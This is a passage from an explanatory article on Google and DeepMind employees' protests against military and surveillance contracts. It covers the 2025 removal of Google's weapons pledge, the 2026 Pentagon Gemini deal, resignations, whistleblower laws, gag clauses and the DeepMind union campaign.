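In the week of Poulson's essay, two of the walkout's organisers accused Google of retaliating against them. One was Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, had co-founded the AI Now Institute, and had also campaigned against Maven and Dragonfly. In early April Google had dissolved an outside advisory council on AI after employees objected to one of its members, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Whittaker said managers then told her she could stay at Google only if she gave up her work on AI ethics, including at the institute.

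Claire Stapleton, who had been at Google for almost 12 years, said that two months after the walkout, her managers told her they would demote her. Later they told her to take medical leave, although she was not ill. Google investigated and reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer, she said.

Google denied retaliating against either of them. The reversal fits Stapleton's complaint but does not prove a motive. According to the ACLU, which disclosed its partnership with AI Now, the organisers said more than 300 colleagues had submitted their own accounts of retaliation. Employees held a sit-in on 1 May, and a couple of hundred gathered in New York.

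Later protesters lost their jobs. On 16 April 2024 employees staged sit-ins at Google offices against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to Israel. Emma Jackson (2025), who organises with No Tech for Apartheid, the group behind the sit-ins, wrote in *I've Worked at Google for Decades. I'm Sickened by What It's Doing* that Google illegally fired 50 people in response, including many who had not directly taken part. Calling the firings illegal is her own judgement.

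Google also made protest harder to organise. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune in 2026 that the company had afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Employees had used such channels to spread the news about Maven.

### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed all four exclusions from its AI Principles, which no longer name any technology that the company will not build. The new principles still refer to international law and human rights, but only as things that Google's oversight and due diligence should take into account. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025), three senators complained that the accompanying blog post did not mention the removal, and asked Pichai to explain the removal.

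Google's 2018 pledges lasted less than seven years. They were the broadest concession employees had won, but Google could withdraw them without anyone's consent.

Just over a year later, the company negotiated to supply its Gemini models to the Pentagon for classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on 27 April that hundreds of the company's AI researchers had urged Pichai to refuse. They warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. Within days, Google agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

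Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google's contract with the Pentagon says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called it "shameful". Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

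Former and current employees gave several reasons why protest had worked in 2018 but failed now. Layoffs had weakened their bargaining position, and companies hoped that AI could replace engineers. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so Google could say it was doing nothing unusual. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic, the one leading AI company to refuse, a supply chain risk and ordered contractors to stop using its products. More money was also at stake. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027 for its autonomous warfare group alone, according to The Next Web.

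The 2026 protest was also much smaller than the 2018 protest against Maven. Its letter had close to 600 signatures when news of the likely deal leaked and about a thousand by early May, compared with nearly 5,000 against Maven. One DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the contract because management had never clearly announced it, which may partly explain why no campaign on the scale of 2018 formed. The failure in 2026 does not prove that a campaign of that size would have failed too.

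Another DeepMind researcher, interviewed in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), doubted that employees' leverage had ever been "very direct" and thought protest works by making a controversial project more trouble than it is worth. That view fits the record better than Poulson's phrase "undeniably effective". Google gave up a small contract with a bad reputation and a bid it might well have lost, but kept a deal that its competitors were also signing. DeepMind staff in London responded by seeking union recognition.

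### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) contrasted Liguori, who objected to what her employer was already doing, with a wave of AI researchers who had quit because they feared AI might one day turn against humanity.

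She had joined in 2023 to work on AI that would route power through the electrical grid more efficiently, and began to question her role when she learned about Nimbus. She signed the April letter. She told Bloomberg that management mainly responded to such concerns by encouraging staff to trust the company's leaders to sign good contracts. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, and left about six months later.

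Like Poulson, Liguori explained her decision to resign in a letter to colleagues and then spoke to The Intercept. Both had taken jobs with peaceful aims and came to fear what governments would do with their employer's technology. Poulson acted on his own and left while he thought he might still influence Google's decision, whereas Liguori joined a collective protest and resigned after it had failed.

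Liguori's objection was also broader than Poulson's. He opposed one product and might have stayed if Google had renounced it. Liguori wrote that she no longer believed the company's technology would have "a net positive impact on society", and that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions would do net harm. Poulson could also tell Google that it was breaking its own published rules on surveillance and human rights, which the company had deleted by the time Liguori resigned.

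## Conscientious objection and the protections Poulson asked for

Poulson's essay appears to have drawn little direct response in print, though several sites shared it without comment. An Italian labour studies bulletin reproduced its opening and subheading, which ended "Workers who refuse to comply deserve protections". The National Community Reinvestment Coalition, an American group that campaigns for fair lending, posted the same opening.

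A week after publication, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, published extracts from the essay under the title *Legislators should support whistle-blower protections to prevent limitations on collective action* (2019). The title made whistleblower law the main point, although the essay turns to legislation only near the end. The extracts included Maven, JEDI and the claim that direct action had been "undeniably effective", but left out the discussion of Dragonfly, where Poulson admitted that organising had not won the statement he wanted. They therefore made protest look more successful than the full essay does.

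### Whether "conscientious objector" fits

The Canadian computer scientist Ronald Baecker (2019) responded to the essay in *Conscientious objector tech workers*. He asked whether "conscientious objector", the term in the essay's later headline, fairly described Poulson, and compared tech workers with soldiers, doctors and nuclear physicists. He did not give a definite answer.

The comparison with soldiers is the weakest. The state may imprison a conscript for refusing a legal duty, whereas Poulson could leave Google with two weeks' notice. He does resemble one kind of military objector that Baecker mentioned, the person who would serve in some wars but not in a particular one. Poulson opposed a single product, not search engines in general. Many governments do not excuse such military objectors. In 1971 the US Supreme Court held that the American exemption covered only those who object to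 all war.

Doctors in many countries can decline certain procedures for reasons of conscience and keep their jobs. Poulson wanted a similar protection for tech workers, though he had no Dragonfly assignment to decline.

Baecker thought physicists were a more direct parallel. After the first American hydrogen bomb test in 1952, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and Joseph Rotblat urged nuclear scientists to speak publicly about the arms race. Their appeal led to a conference at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. Some physicists stayed away because they did not want to politicise science or feared being called Communists. Rotblat's own history, which Baecker did not mention, is even closer to Poulson's. He left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, once he believed that Germany was not building a bomb, and later campaigned in public.

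By the usual definitions, then, Poulson resigned in protest and later became a whistleblower. The best argument for calling him a conscientious objector is his belief, which Taghabon reported, that Google may have used his work in Dragonfly. Unlike a soldier, who knows when he has been ordered to fight, an engineer who improves a shared search system may be helping a project he has never heard of, and resigning may be the only sure way to stop.

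The label also fails to distinguish between refusing a task, resigning and disclosing information. Someone who refuses a task stays employed but risks being fired. Someone who resigns gives up the income and most of their influence inside the company. Someone who discloses information, before or after leaving, risks a lawsuit. The engineers known as the Group of Nine refused, Poulson resigned and then disclosed, and The Intercept's anonymous sources disclosed while still at Google. After the 2016 presidential election, almost 3,000 tech workers signed the Never Again pledge, which Baecker cited. They vowed not to help the US government build databases to target people by race, religion or national origin, and promised to refuse, resign or disclose if necessary.

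### What Poulson proposed, and what has happened since

In its December 2018 annual report, the AI Now Institute (2018) had already grouped the same people together, recommending that technology companies protect "conscientious objectors, employee organizing, and ethical whistleblowers". It said workers should have a right to know what they are working on and be able to abstain from it without retaliation. The institute addressed this recommendation to companies, whereas Poulson wanted legislators to act. His approach has the advantage that a company cannot repeal a law the way Google later deleted the pledges in its AI Principles.

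Poulson's model was the European Union's whistleblower directive, which the European Parliament had approved a week before his essay appeared. It bars employers from punishing current or former workers who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of EU law in fields such as product safety, consumer protection and data privacy. Workers may report within the company or to an authority. They may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, if the danger to the public is urgent, or if reporting to the authorities would be risky or futile. The directive also prevents employers from suing workers for breaking confidentiality if the workers had good reason to think the disclosure necessary.

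EU countries had until December 2021 to adopt these rules. In March 2025 the EU's highest court fined Germany and four other countries for missing the deadline. The EU's AI Act of 2024 added breaches of the Act to the violations that workers can report.

Neither the United States nor Canada has a general law like this for private companies. California passed a narrower one, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing employees who report a "catastrophic risk". This is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to managers or public authorities.

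The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting employees and contractors who tell regulators or Congress about illegal conduct involving AI or about a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

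**Organising.** Poulson wrote that technology companies were "quietly fighting" to limit employees' legal protections for organising. He gave no example, but Bloomberg had reported in January 2019 that Google's lawyers had urged the US labour board to overturn a rule that let employees organise through their work email. Google said that this was one of many possible defences in a legal case and that it was not lobbying for a change. The board abandoned the rule that December.

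American law protects employees who act together over their pay and conditions, whether or not they have a union. The law is less clear about how far it protects employees who object to what their employer sells or to whom. Unions remain rare in the industry. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites official figures showing that 3.7 percent of American computer and mathematical workers belong to a union, compared with 10 percent in other industries.

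Nonprofits now do some of the work that Poulson wanted a dedicated legal defence fund to do. Whistleblower Aid, founded in 2017, represented Frances Haugen after she disclosed Facebook's internal research in 2021. AIWI directs people in the AI industry to free legal advice and encourages them to seek it before a crisis. Defending someone against a company of Google's size costs much more than giving advice, so a fund that promised a full defence would need a great deal of money.

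Poulson wanted a binding instrument, and the main candidate is a treaty that governments have been negotiating at the United Nations. Ecuador and South Africa proposed it, and the Human Rights Council agreed in 2014 to begin work, although the United States and the council's EU members opposed the decision. Governments were still negotiating the text in October 2025, and the treaty is not in force. Because of the Supreme Court's Cisco ruling, victims would probably need a new act of Congress to sue companies in the United States, even if the country joined the treaty.

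### Applying the protections to Poulson's case

Poulson's case shows how differently these proposals work. Nobody had shown that Dragonfly was illegal, and Poulson worked in Toronto, resigned, and then went to the press and to senators.

A right to know could have helped Poulson sooner than the other protections he asked for. If Google had been required to tell employees when Dragonfly might use their work, he could have objected in 2017, more than a year earlier than he did. The company had invested less in the project then, and he would have had more time to find allies.

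A right to abstain would have helped Poulson less. To keep his work out of Dragonfly, Google would have had to remove it from the shared search code, or he would have had to stop improving results for Chinese speakers everywhere. Abstaining also would not have met his objection to profiting from the project.

Legal protection for organising would mainly have helped the 1,400 colleagues who signed the August letter and stayed. American labour law does not usually cover people working in Canada, as Poulson did. He also lacked allies more than legal rights, and had no contact with the letter's organisers.

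Whistleblower laws would have helped Poulson little. Their usual remedies are reinstatement and back pay for fired employees, but he had resigned. They also generally require a suspected breach of law or a serious danger. His letter to the Senate came closest to alleging a breach when it discussed the failure of Google's privacy review, because a federal order had required Google since 2011 to maintain a comprehensive privacy programme. His other points concerned human rights abuses that American law did not clearly forbid a company to assist.

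Even under a North American law modeled on the EU directive, Poulson might have lost his protection because he spoke to The Intercept before he wrote to the senators. The directive normally requires a worker to go to the authorities before the press. Poulson could have argued that the danger was urgent or that no authority was likely to act, but Google could have disputed both claims.

SB 53 would not have covered Poulson. He was not responsible for managing catastrophic risks, and the harm he feared was that police would arrest dissidents one at a time. Grassley's bill fits his letter better because it covers reports to Congress. He would still have had to show that Dragonfly posed the kind of danger the bill describes and whom it endangered, since the people at risk were in China. The bill would not have protected his interviews with the press.

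A defence fund would have helped regardless of whether Dragonfly was legal. Poulson publicly described internal code and a blacklist, so he faced some risk that Google would accuse him of breaking confidentiality. AIWI lists his legal support as unknown. Before he spoke, a lawyer could have told him which disclosures were risky and whether to write to the senators first.

The treaty would have helped Poulson indirectly if it had led the United States to ban companies from assisting in political repression. He could then have reported Dragonfly as a suspected violation of the law, and ordinary whistleblower protections might have applied to him. His proposals therefore depend on one another more than he suggests in the essay.

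### Contracts that forbid criticism

Poulson ended his New York Times essay by arguing that companies whose work is morally defensible "should have nothing to fear from discussions" of its human rights implications. DeepMind's employment contracts discouraged such discussions. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who resigned in October 2026, was bound by a lifetime agreement not to disparage the company. A law against unfair dismissal would not have removed her fear of a lawsuit. Liguori said she had always been prepared to lose her job for her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different".

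Liguori made the contract public. Another DeepMind researcher resigned over military work in the same month, and colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts for the clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Google then said it would drop the restriction for new hires but leave existing contracts unchanged. In early November an executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving. By 1 December, according to Steinhorn, Google was looking to amend the existing contracts too. Amending them matters because a company can go back on a promise not to enforce a clause much more easily than it can restore a deleted clause.

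British law already prevents employers from using a contract to stop workers reporting a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. Moral criticism of a lawful military contract is harder to fit into these categories. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced new limits on non-disclosure agreements in November 2026, but they are for victims of crime or workplace harassment. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who wrote a critical memoir about the company, called for a wider ban that would also free AI workers to speak. She argued in a lecture that parliaments, the press and the law are all outside the companies, while "the people who know are on the inside", according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026), which summarised the Guardian's coverage.

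### The union campaign at DeepMind

Before she resigned, Liguori had also taken part in a campaign to unionise DeepMind's London office. The campaign began after Google deleted its pledge on weapons in February 2025. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted to seek recognition, with 98 percent in favour. Nolan noted that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted, so the figure does not measure support among all staff.

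The members wanted Google to recognise their union jointly with another, Unite. They made three demands about DeepMind's work:

- that Google restore its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- that it create an independent body to oversee ethics;
- that each employee have a right to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds.

They also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

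On 19 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Under British rules, the two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate and could extend that period, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to order recognition.

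The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the committee for confirmation that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarised a WIRED report, quoted union official John Chadfield as saying that management had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an earlier application by the same two unions concerning Google UK, but Google still had no recognised union in Britain in May 2026.

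*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed in November to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices. A new law had just given unions a right to enter workplaces, so the agreement is weak evidence that Google had become more sympathetic to unions.

On 1 December Steinhorn reported that DeepMind's London staff would vote "soon", but gave no date. She put the number of staff at 1,200, compared with 1,000 in earlier reports, and wrote that the union would win if more people voted for it than against. Her newsletter belongs to The Worker Agency, which campaigns for workers, and she relied on Liguori and two anonymous supporters of the union. They believed that staff had more bargaining power than most employees because DeepMind could not easily replace its researchers and feared losing them.

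Winning the ballot would not give employees a right to refuse. Google told AFP that it had declined a request to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind now argues a union could negotiate only these subjects. Google is largely right about the law. When the committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and over anything else only if it agrees to.

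The union could still press for more. British law protects strikes over terms of employment, and a right to refuse certain work is arguably such a term. It is harder to argue that a demand for Google to cancel its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries concerns terms of employment. The individual right may therefore be easier to pursue lawfully, although it would achieve less.

### The case against a right to refuse

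Google's public statements have addressed union recognition, not the merits of a right to refuse work. An employer has several reasons to resist such a right. It needs to be able to assign work, and if enough specialists refused the same task, they could block a product it can legally sell. Colleagues would have to do the work objectors turned down. Unlike conscripts, DeepMind researchers can leave, and they have skills other employers want.

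The first of these worries is easy to exaggerate, because an employee who declines a task does not stop the company from giving it to somebody else, as Google could have done when the Group of Nine refused to build the air gap. The argument that objectors can simply resign is weaker than it looks, because when they leave, the company loses the people most likely to warn it about a harmful project. Liguori told Breese that there was value in "infighting from the inside", though she eventually found it too exhausting to continue.

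Deciding which objections should count is harder. One engineer might refuse to work for the Israeli military, and another might refuse to work for a hospital that performs abortions or on a safety filter he considers censorship. Laws for doctors often avoid this problem by naming the procedures doctors may decline. DeepMind's staff could similarly seek a right to refuse only weapons and surveillance work, and the independent ethics body they want could settle disputed cases.

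General-purpose AI poses a more serious difficulty. Google supplies Gemini to the Pentagon as well as to the public, so a researcher who improves the model's reasoning may also make it more useful to the military. She could refuse to adapt it for military customers, but they would still benefit from her other work. To avoid contributing at all, she would have to stop working on Gemini, which for many DeepMind staff would mean changing jobs. Poulson faced the same problem with Google's search engine in 2018.
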